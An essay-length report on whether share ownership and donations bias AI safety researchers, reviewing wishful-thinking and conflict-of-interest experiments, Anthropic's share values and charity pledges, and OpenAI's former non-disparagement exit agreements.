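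Margalit and Shayo found little evidence that the size of the shift depended on how well people's investments had done, which makes it hard to explain the shift as gratitude for profits or a wish to protect them. They attribute the shift to growing familiarity with markets and declining distrust of them. Real money may have been necessary, since they detected no effect among people who played with fantasy money and only a small, uncertain one among those who traded baseball assets. But detecting an effect in one group and not in another does not prove that the two groups differ.

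Participants on the left moved further than those on the right. They had been the most critical of markets, and became noticeably less so after six weeks of taking part in one. A safety researcher who joins an AI company despite distrusting it might also become less critical as its methods and people become familiar. Colleagues without shares would get to know the company too, but the English results suggest that a personal stake makes people pay more attention.

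The Israeli experiment only partly supports the English one. Israelis who traded shares showed no clear change in their overall views on economic policy, or in their views on a proposal to cut the tax on stock market gains, where a shareholder's interest is most obvious. The effect of a stake in the market on opinions apparently varies by country.

### Predicting the price one hopes for

Votes and values have no correct answer, so the share experiments cannot measure whether anyone became less accurate. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) asked 145 Oxford students to predict wheat prices. Some played farmers, who would earn more if the price rose, and others played bakers, who would earn more if it fell. Everyone saw the same 12 charts and predicted each price on day 100, within a range of £4,000 to £16,000. Each £1,000 of imaginary profit earned them £1 in real money, and an accurate prediction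 earned a bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

The predictions could not affect the price, so students had good reason to report their best guess. A cautious farmer had a reason to guess low, because the bonus would then make up for poor profits if the price was low. Farmers nevertheless predicted prices £452 higher on average than bakers did. This difference is just under 4% of the possible range and would very rarely arise by chance. The estimate excludes 13 students who admitted to deliberately skewing their predictions, and including them lowers it to £390.

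The gap was much larger where the charts were hard to read. It was £635 on the six charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the other six.

Mayraz used the bonus to compare two theories of why people believe what they want. In the first, which the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and trade that pleasure off against the cost of being wrong. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives

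bias = w × k × σ² / a

where w reflects how much the person values pleasant anticipation, k is how strongly her earnings depend on the price, σ² measures her uncertainty, and a is the size of the reward for accuracy. In Mayraz's own theory, desire distorts belief directly, and nobody weighs up the costs:

bias = ψ × k × σ²

where ψ is the person's general optimism. In both formulas the bias grows with the stake and with uncertainty, but only in the first does it shrink when accuracy pays better.

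With the £1 bonus, the gap between farmers and bakers was £298. According to the first formula, a bonus five times as large should have cut it to about £60, but the measured gap was £645. The increase may be due to chance, though Mayraz could reject the predicted fall. If this result is right, a company could not eliminate wishful thinking among its staff just by paying them more for accurate forecasts.

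The test of whether the size of the stake matters was inconclusive. When Mayraz halved the amount that students earned from a favourable price, the gap fell from £495 to £260, as both formulas predict. But the lower figure comes from only 24 students, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Mayraz also gave everyone in a session the same role, so the comparison rests on only 12 sessions. Mayraz asks other researchers to repeat the experiment.

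### Null results and failed replications

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to reproduce Mayraz's finding but instead found apparent pessimism, according to the literature review in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). The review also lists a study by Coutts that found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and one by Barron that found no evidence that people weigh good and bad news about winning money differently. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes affected which outcome people predicted, but not how probable they said it was.

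That distinction matters for AI, where surveys often ask for a probability of catastrophe. Someone who plans as if all will go well might still give an unbiased answer.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that having a stake in an outcome causes arousal, which people mistake for a sign that the outcome is likely, whether they want it or dread it. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not replicate the result, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect.

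More recently, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) reported five experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs towards what they wanted. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed three of them, this time including participants whom Melnikoff and Strohminger had excluded, and the findings held. They found no data for the fourth experiment and could reproduce the fifth only partly.

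People's actions may be more biased than their stated beliefs. According to Seybert and Bloomfield's *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (2009), the earlier evidence for wishful thinking was weak, but the evidence that people bet more heavily on outcomes they want was strong. In their laboratory markets, such bets then distorted beliefs. Similarly, if several respected engineers stake their careers on a company's success, a newcomer may take their commitment as evidence that the company's plans are sound.

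### Fear without money

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments gave mixed results because they used the prospect of a good outcome rather than the threat of a bad one. In their first experiment, 60 participants in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock in the next few seconds. Participants were worse at recognising the pattern associated with a shock, even though they earned more for accurate answers and their answers had no effect on whether the shock came.

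Three more experiments, with 1,054 people online, replaced the shock with a loss of money and produced the same bias. In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the same kind of payment either as a loss or as a gain. People were wishful about losses but pessimistic about gains.

Engelmann and colleagues model the bias as

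W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where W is the amount of wishful thinking, σ is how much the person suffers from dread, q is the chance that a threatening pattern brings a shock, Z is how bad the shock is, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental cost of fooling oneself, which is higher when the evidence is clear. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, a bigger prize should reduce the bias. In the first three experiments it did not, even when the bonus rose 200-fold. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether a screen held more red or blue dots, so they could find the answer by counting. A bigger prize then did reduce wishful thinking, but only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Bigger losses made people more anxious without clearly making them more wishful.

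Many people in the AI safety movement fear for their own lives and their children's. These experiments suggest that such fear could lead them to underestimate the danger, although critics of the movement usually suppose that fear leads people to exaggerate it. A charity researcher who owns no shares would feel the same pull towards reassurance. If risk estimates fell equally among people with and without shares, either fear or new evidence could therefore explain the fall.

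But the laboratory threats lasted only seconds, and a possible catastrophe decades away may affect beliefs differently. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, found no correlation between people's wishful thinking in the experiments and their worry about climate change.

The difference between losses and gains could also matter for equity. A recruit may see promised shares as a possible gain, while Ines, who has $600,000 in vested shares, may see bad news about her company as a threatened loss. If the laboratory result carried over to equity, she would be more tempted than the recruit to disbelieve the news.

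### Taking a side

People can have a stake in an answer because of who they work for, even when their pay does not depend on it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. Imagining a client affected the auditors' judgment even though they had good reason to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

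The second experiment used real money and put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents valued the company in a report that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

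The agents seem to have believed their own valuations. If they had exaggerated only to please their clients, they would have stopped in private, where they earned more by being honest. When asked how much their role had lowered their valuations, buyers' agents said $130,000 on average, although their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's profit, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards. The bias did not differ significantly between these arrangements. But with 56 agents spread over two sides and three kinds of pay, each combination contained only about nine people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay and does not establish that the bias came from loyalty alone.

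In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. The two sides' private estimates again differed, averaging $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people who read evidence from one side's point of view cannot later reread it neutrally. If so, an AI company that gave its safety testers no shares would remove one source of bias, but not the bias that comes from seeing each new model as their own side's product.

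### Moral seduction

Four years earlier, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had proposed a theory of how such bias builds up over a career. Their theory, which they called moral seduction, holds that most compromised professionals never decide to be dishonest. Pressure to slant their conclusions accumulates gradually, each judgment seems justified when they make it, and they come to regard critics as ignorant outsiders.

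Auditing was their main example. The law requires auditors to be independent, but the managers whose accounts they check hire and pay them. Stock analysts face a similar conflict when their bank hopes for business from the companies they rate. In 2000, as the Nasdaq fell by 41%, 99% of analysts' recommendations were still "strong buy", "buy" or "hold".

For Ines, the process might begin with a reasonable decision to release a model that failed a minor test, because the fault is easy to fix. She would then judge the next exception against the standard set by this one. After three years she may approve a model she would have blocked in her first month, without remembering ever lowering her standards.

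The theory implies that her sincerity is poor evidence of her independence, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recommend scepticism when auditors vouch for themselves. But that scepticism becomes unfair if a denial of bias counts as a symptom of bias, because then no honest professional can clear herself. Critics would need evidence beyond her own account, such as a record of which test results led her to block a model in successive years. The 2010 experiments support the claim that people don't notice the full extent of their bias, but they didn't test whether it grows gradually, because each was a single exercise.

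### Whether disclosure protects the audience

A common remedy for a conflict of interest is to tell the audience about it. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes an experiment in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy. Advisers with private information helped other people estimate an unknown value. The estimators earned money for accuracy, while the advisers gained if the estimates were too high.

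Estimators who were warned of the advisers' conflict of interest made less accurate estimates than those who were not. Advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimators had been warned, perhaps because they felt that the warning made it acceptable to mislead them. The estimators did discount the advice, but by far too little. The researchers explain this by arguing that hearing a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it, even when she distrusts its source.

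Church and Kuang objected that these estimators had no real alternative to the advice and no way to punish bad advisers. In their experiment, an investor could refuse to invest, in which case the adviser earned nothing extra. Some investors could also pay to have a bad adviser penalised. Under these conditions, disclosure no longer made advisers more biased, but disclosure alone did not make them honest enough. When disclosure was combined with the power to punish, advisers became markedly less biased and investors more accurate.

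In this experiment, the investor could tell that the advice was bad, and punishment was certain once the investor had paid for it. A reader who learns that a forecaster of AI risk owns shares in Anthropic may be unable to judge the forecast or be sure that a bad one will be punished, because it may concern events decades away. This limits what disclosure alone can achieve in AI safety. Disclosure should work better for claims that somebody can check soon, where a false statement would damage the adviser's reputation.

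### From $50 to a fortune

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with those at an AI company. The Israeli assets were worth roughly a day's average wage, while Ines's vested shares are worth at least 6,000 times as much. The effect can't be assumed to grow in proportion, because doubling the assets made little difference in Israel, and larger losses did not clearly increase wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' work. Unlike $50, a fortune might motivate Ines to deliberately guard her words while keeping her beliefs. Studies of stock options and whistleblowing bear more directly on that possibility.

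Employees also hold their stakes for years. The longest of the trading experiments lasted seven weeks, and follow-ups a year later still found changed opinions. Four years of vesting, among colleagues with the same shares, might shift opinions further, or might give people time to notice their bias and correct it. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show which happens.

The participants received their stakes by lottery, whereas AI company staff apply for theirs, so employees' views could have differed from outsiders' before anyone received a share. Choosing a stake may also change belief in a way that receiving one does not. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse once they had bet on it. They had risked both their money and their pride in their own judgment. A researcher who leaves a university to join an AI company risks much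 more, and evidence that the company is dangerous would threaten her self-respect as well as her wealth.

In both Mayraz's and Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, bias was largest where the evidence was least clear. Mayraz points out that people with a lot at stake have reason to seek better information, which should reduce their bias, but adds that lasting disagreement among experts is a sign of uncertainty that research will not soon remove. Experts still disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they can often settle whether a model passed a particular test by rerunning the test. If shares do bias AI company staff, the bias should therefore be small in their reports of test results and much larger in their forecasts of catastrophe.

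## Financial records: grants, salaries and share wealth in AI safety

The people in the trading experiments held assets worth at most $100. Far larger sums reached the AI safety movement, and grant announcements, securities filings and press reports show roughly how much and when. At first, rich donors from outside the AI industry supplied much of the money and gave some of it to an AI company. By November 2026, the founders and staff of another AI company, Anthropic, had promised charities far more than the movement's main donor was worth.

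### The main foundation and its grant to OpenAI

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune, and Open Philanthropy later chose its grants. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient now runs separate funds for AI safety, global health and other causes, and invites anyone who gives more than $250,000 a year to join them. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

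Estimates of Coefficient's total giving differ. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, said Coefficient had directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Earlier that year Transformer described $37.8 billion as nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given away, which implies a total of about $4 billion. The higher figure may include promises not yet paid, such as a commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell that Coefficient raised to $1 billion in July. Both totals include global health and animal welfare, so only part of either went to AI safety.

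Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, has an unusually full public record. In March 2017 the foundation recommended $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research. That October the foundation recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked only on safety (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

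The foundation expected to gain more from a close relationship with OpenAI than from the research its money would fund. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked on risk without building advanced systems. It also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve career options for people who wanted to do it. In Stark and Bainbridge's theory, members' status rises as a by-product of ordinary life, whereas the foundation deliberately tried to raise it as a way to make AI safer.

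The foundation disagreed with OpenAI when the company launched in 2015 with an emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible. By 2017 the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had since published material closer to the foundation's view. By the foundation's account, then, OpenAI had moved towards its position before the grant. OpenAI's staff reviewed that account before publication.

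The two organisations also had close personal ties. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for such a partnership. Two of its advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all this but did not say whether Amodei or Christiano had helped to pick OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky, now Daniela's husband, also works.

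Outsiders cannot count such ties across later grants. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017 the foundation generally stopped publishing them and removed most old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or needed in order to understand a grant.

The size of a grant is a poor guide to how much the recipient depends on it. Open Philanthropy preferred not to supply too much of any organisation's budget. It was comfortable with its grant to OpenAI because OpenAI had other large sources of income, and it acknowledged that this was less true of its other grantees in AI safety. Losing the foundation's support could have done more harm to an institute that depended on $1.25 million a year from it than to OpenAI, which received eight times as much.

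### The FTX money

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known advocate of "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job to donate more. His FTX Foundation made its grants to effective altruist causes through the Future Fund. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Non-profits that had counted on money promised by the Future Fund lost it. Some that had already received grants faced clawbacks, demands to return money so that a bankrupt company's creditors can share it. A list of the grants announced in 2022 would therefore overstate how much the movement kept.

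Unlike growing wealth, the collapse might help researchers test whether money influenced the fund's grantees, because the money disappeared through fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange and not because anyone had changed their mind about AI. They could compare what grantees published before and after 2022 with the work of similar groups that the fund never supported. But the scandal also damaged effective altruism's reputation, which gave grantees a separate reason to be careful about what they said.

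Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned from the episode not to rely too heavily on one funder. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, expects gifts of Anthropic shares to be safer in one respect. He told Transformer that even if the AI industry failed, nobody would claw back donations from equity that employees had earned legitimately.

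### Pay, posts and prestige

Charities and universities have no shares to offer their staff, so comparing salaries understates how much more AI companies can pay. NDTV Profit put OpenAI's average stock compensation at $1.5 million per employee, nearly three times the salary the company advertised for its head of preparedness.

According to estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private companies' shares, reported by Mint, more than half of Anthropic's employees (about 2,800 of some 5,300) held equity worth more than $10 million after the listing, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. The estimates cover all staff, from safety researchers to salespeople, and measure the value of holdings, not cash received.

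In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, promised to donate everything he earned above £20,000 a year. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that he expected to give about £1 million over his career. Over 40 years, that is £25,000 a year, which implies an average income of about £45,000. Prices have risen since, and philosophers earn less than computer scientists, but a fortune of $10 million is still many times what Ord expected to donate in his whole career.

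Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its September 2026 staff must have joined in the 21 months between. Comparing their opinions before and after they joined would require earlier evidence, such as old papers or forum posts, and many of them will have left none about AI risk.

Anthropic still recruits at effective altruism events. Nearly 30 of its employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. According to Transformer, that was more than twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. The registrations suggest that Anthropic hires from the movement, but they don't show how many people it hires this way. A better measure would track whether each year's graduates of AI safety training programmes went to companies, universities,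 charities or government.

Some people bring prestige to an AI company without owning shares in it. The economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. Such an appointment can make AI safety more respectable. The philosopher Amanda Askell, by contrast, is an employee who shapes the ethical framework of Anthropic's models.

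Several of the people who grew rich already had good prospects. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, knew each other as doctoral students. Kaplan recalls that on the way to an event for holders of an academic fellowship, they discussed which charities could do the most good. Amodei joined Giving What We Can in 2010, while still a student, as its 43rd member. Unlike the farmers' sons in Everton's survey, who started near the bottom of society, both men had the education and connections of an elite before Anthropic existed and its shares made them vastly richer. They were also interested in philanthropy before they had much to give.

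### What Anthropic's shares became worth

Investors' valuations of Anthropic rose very quickly. The company was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and bought back shares from staff at that valuation in May, The Decoder reported. It was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, when it raised another $13 billion (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). Funding rounds valued it at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May (Ruwitch, 2026). The November offer price of $83 a share implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares the company had promised to issue.

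Consider an employee whose vested shares were worth $1 million in March 2025. Assume that she sold none, received no more and paid no tax. Her stake at the time of the listing would be:

value in November 2026 = $1 million × (1,500 / 61.5) × (1 − d)

Here d is dilution, the fall in her fraction of the company as it issues new shares to other people. With no dilution, her stake would be worth $24.4 million. But the September 2025 funding round, the shares sold in the listing and a block of shares that Anthropic set aside for public benefit would together reduce her fraction by about 16%, and other funding rounds would reduce it further. If d is 25%, her stake would be worth $18.3 million.

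| Date | Company's value | Her stake, ignoring dilution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $3.0 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $6.2 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $15.7 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $24.4 million |

If she had sold a fifth of her shares in the 2025 buyback, she would have received $200,000. Under the 25% assumption, those shares would have been worth about $3.7 million at the listing. Anthropic employees who sold early out of caution missed large gains, and their colleagues could see how much they had missed.

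Less than two weeks after the February 2026 funding round, Anthropic opened a tender offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. The 2025 buyback had come to several hundred million dollars. Buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers, which Transformer links to many staff believing that even a $380 billion valuation was too low.

This reluctance complicates any study that compares shareholders' opinions with other people's. Employees who expected Anthropic to succeed had reason to keep their shares, while doubters had reason to sell. If the people with the largest holdings were later the most optimistic about the company, their optimism might be why they had kept their shares. A researcher would have to measure opinions before each chance to sell.

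### The listing and the dates of sale

Anthropic sold its shares to the public above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The employee with $18.3 million at the offer price could have sold a tenth of her holding that day for about $2.1 million. The Associated Press reported that many staff must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, so she might have had to keep most of the rest until then.

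Companies that list their shares usually bar insiders from selling for a period, called a lock-up, to keep heavy selling from pushing the price down. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists from a prospectus issued before the final price was set. Employees, directors other than the founders, and some other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. Up to 1.7 billion more become available for sale just after the company's results for 2026.

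Researchers can use these dates to test whether staff speak more freely once they can sell their shares. If they do, the change should be largest after the big release in 2027. Researchers could record that prediction now.

Anthropic's trading rules will make the result harder to interpret. According to Mint, most employees must later sell through plans made in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between the plan and the sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. An employee might feel free to speak when she signs the plan, when the sale goes through or only when she has sold everything. Outsiders would rarely know any of those dates for an ordinary member of staff.

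### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the value of those pledges has risen with the share price. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a *Forbes* estimate that each founder had $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. Transformer calculated that they were worth $37.8 billion at the $380 billion valuation a month later. At the offer price in November, they were worth $112 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day of trading, which added about $19 billion to the pledges on paper, over twice what Coefficient had directed to all its causes since 2014.

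The founders can change their minds, because their pledges are not legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) draws attention to the wording from which it takes its title.

Even a founder who keeps the promise will still be extremely rich. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder held between 241 million and 246 million shares at the end of September. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion, and the fifth left after the pledge would be worth about $4 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing. At the offer price, each sale would have brought in about $280 million. Seven sales of that size add up to about 23.65 million shares, the number that existing shareholders sold in the final offering.

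Anthropic's founders could give away most of their shares and still decide much of what the company does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before a public offering, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company the founders organised. A founder can sell or donate up to 98% of the shares he or she holds at the time of the listing and keep a say in how that single share votes. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

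### Employee pledges and company matching

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the company's scheme for matching pledged shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged. Staff hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic gives one share for each.

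Suppose two employees each have $10 million in vested shares and pledge the maximum. The earlier hire gives up $5 million, the company adds $15 million, and charities receive $20 million. The later hire gives up $2.5 million, the company adds the same amount, and charities receive $5 million. The earlier hire keeps $5 million and the later hire $7.5 million, so both remain wealthy and still gain if the share price rises.

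Anthropic told investors that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion, depending on the share price at the time of transfer. The company would therefore add roughly $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which falls between the two matching rates. Other shareholders bear the cost because new shares dilute theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had begun to record this cost as a non-cash expense.

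Employees who pledge to donate their shares may also gain more say in Anthropic than colleagues who keep all of theirs. The company created Class E shares for employees other than the founders. These shares carry no right to profits and a vote on only a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. He also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

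She may also gain prestige by giving her money away. Charity representatives have visited the company's San Francisco offices to discuss employees' giving, Takvim reports, and Shorb expects anyone who can find a future billionaire's email address to be "knocking down their door". Charities were courting an AI company's staff by 2026, whereas in 2017 a foundation paid $30 million for a close relationship with an AI company.

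At least 50 current and former employees have also pledged to donate a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Takvim. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety, so the pledge evidently does not bind employees to the company's views.

### How pledged shares tie charities to the price

When someone pledges shares to a cause, they give up the shares, but the cause benefits if the price rises. Suppose an AI safety institute expects 1,000 shares from an early Anthropic employee, plus 3,000 in matching. The gift would be worth $332,000 at the offer price, about $389,000 at the first day's close, and $166,000 if the price fell to half the offer price. The institute's budget for next year would depend on Anthropic's share price even if it disapproved of the company.

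The tie ends if the institute receives the shares and sells them immediately. It lasts longer if the donor uses a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she recommends grants over time. She has already given the money away but still chooses who gets it and when, so the institute has reason to stay on good terms with her whatever happens to the share price. Critics predict that donors from the industry will avoid groups that oppose it, and Transformer says the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much.

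Anthropic's own charitable body, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, is tied directly to the company's share price. It received about 847 million shares, just under 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board can add up to two percentage points to that stake each time the share price rises by half, starting at $124.50. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study the effects of AI on workers.

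The movement's older donors have an interest in Anthropic too. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in the company early. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that in 2025 the couple moved their stake into a non-profit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. That non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic's value rises.

It is uncertain how much of the new money will reach AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that effective altruist and AI safety organisations will receive much of it, but groups working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. The US Treasury secretary announced that at least one founder would give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion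 a year in intended philanthropy. If 2% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $740 million a year.

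## Exit contracts and company data: how shares affect what employees say

Shares might change what AI company staff believe, as the trading experiments suggest, or they might only make staff careful about what they say. The best-documented case of such caution is at OpenAI, which for about five years told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Economists have looked for a similar effect at companies accused of false accounting, but their results are less certain.

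### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitled the holder to a share of future profits and vested over time like ordinary shares. People who left received a separation letter and a "general release", a document in which an employee normally gives up the right to sue. The letter required anyone with vested units to sign the release within 60 days to keep them, according to a passage from Vox that the blogger Hasnain reproduces.

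The release covered much more than lawsuits. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, quotes several of its clauses. Leavers promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone and to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain why they had gone quiet. Anyone who broke these promises would owe OpenAI for all the resulting damage. The clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so it appeared to cover true criticism too.

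According to the post, OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017. It tied them to equity later. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, dated that provision to 2019, and a commenter who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, had no equity to lose.

Some departing employees had far less than 60 days to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after a week, which left little time to find a lawyer (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). After one former employee refused to sign the first version and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him that it could prevent him from selling it. A commenter in *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA* explains that holders could sell units only in tender offers that OpenAI controlled.

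### The Vox reports and OpenAI's response

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned within hours of each other. Former colleagues said almost nothing about why. On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, offering an explanation for the silence.

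Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if a departing employee declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and said he was embarrassed by it and had not known about it.

Vox then published some of the documents, from hundreds of leaked pages. Kwon had signed the 60-day letter. Altman had signed the papers, dated 10 April 2023, that set up the holding company for employees' equity. Business Insider drew attention to passages in those papers that gave OpenAI sweeping powers. Altman's signature makes it harder to blame the provision on a careless personnel department, though it does not prove that he read every clause. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and took responsibility for the delay.

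On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that most of them were also now free to criticise the company. The exceptions were those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

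### How the contract worked without enforcement

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, but a company does not need to carry out a threat if almost everyone complies.

Suppose Ines, the imaginary engineer with $600,000 in vested shares, receives similar papers and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that her company would cancel the shares of someone who refused. Refusing would still cost her an expected 0.1 × $600,000 = $60,000. Signing costs her nothing that day, and she may have no criticism in mind. If she learns something alarming two years later, she will already have given up the right to talk about it.

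The secrecy clause also misled outsiders. Suppose that 100 people leave a company, 50 of them have serious criticisms, and 40% of critics normally go public. Outsiders who know that rate would hear from 20 critics and correctly estimate that there were 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. If an exit contract deters all but one critic from speaking, outsiders who don't know about the contract would estimate 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. They would conclude that nearly everyone left satisfied, even though half still had serious criticisms.

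Withdrawing the contract did not immediately produce a wave of criticism, which suggests that the contract alone had not kept people quiet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but soon after the release it counted five who had publicly said they were free. The rest were not necessarily content. The 2017 employee explained that OpenAI's email allowed criticism of the company but not disclosure that the agreement had existed, so the employee asked for permission before telling anyone. People who had joined later received a broader message. Many former staff also still owned units and needed OpenAI's permission to sell them.

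### The dispute over how far the terms reached

That list at first treated the agreement as a ban on anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. This was a concern because some former staff had gone on to test AI models or work at government AI safety institutes, where doing the job well might hurt the company. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause on "interference" only stopped leavers from poaching OpenAI's business relationships. The clause's wording supports him, since it lists employees, suppliers, vendors and investors. The list acknowledged that he might be right. But the ban on disparaging statements was in a separate sentence, so Hilton's reading would leave it in place.

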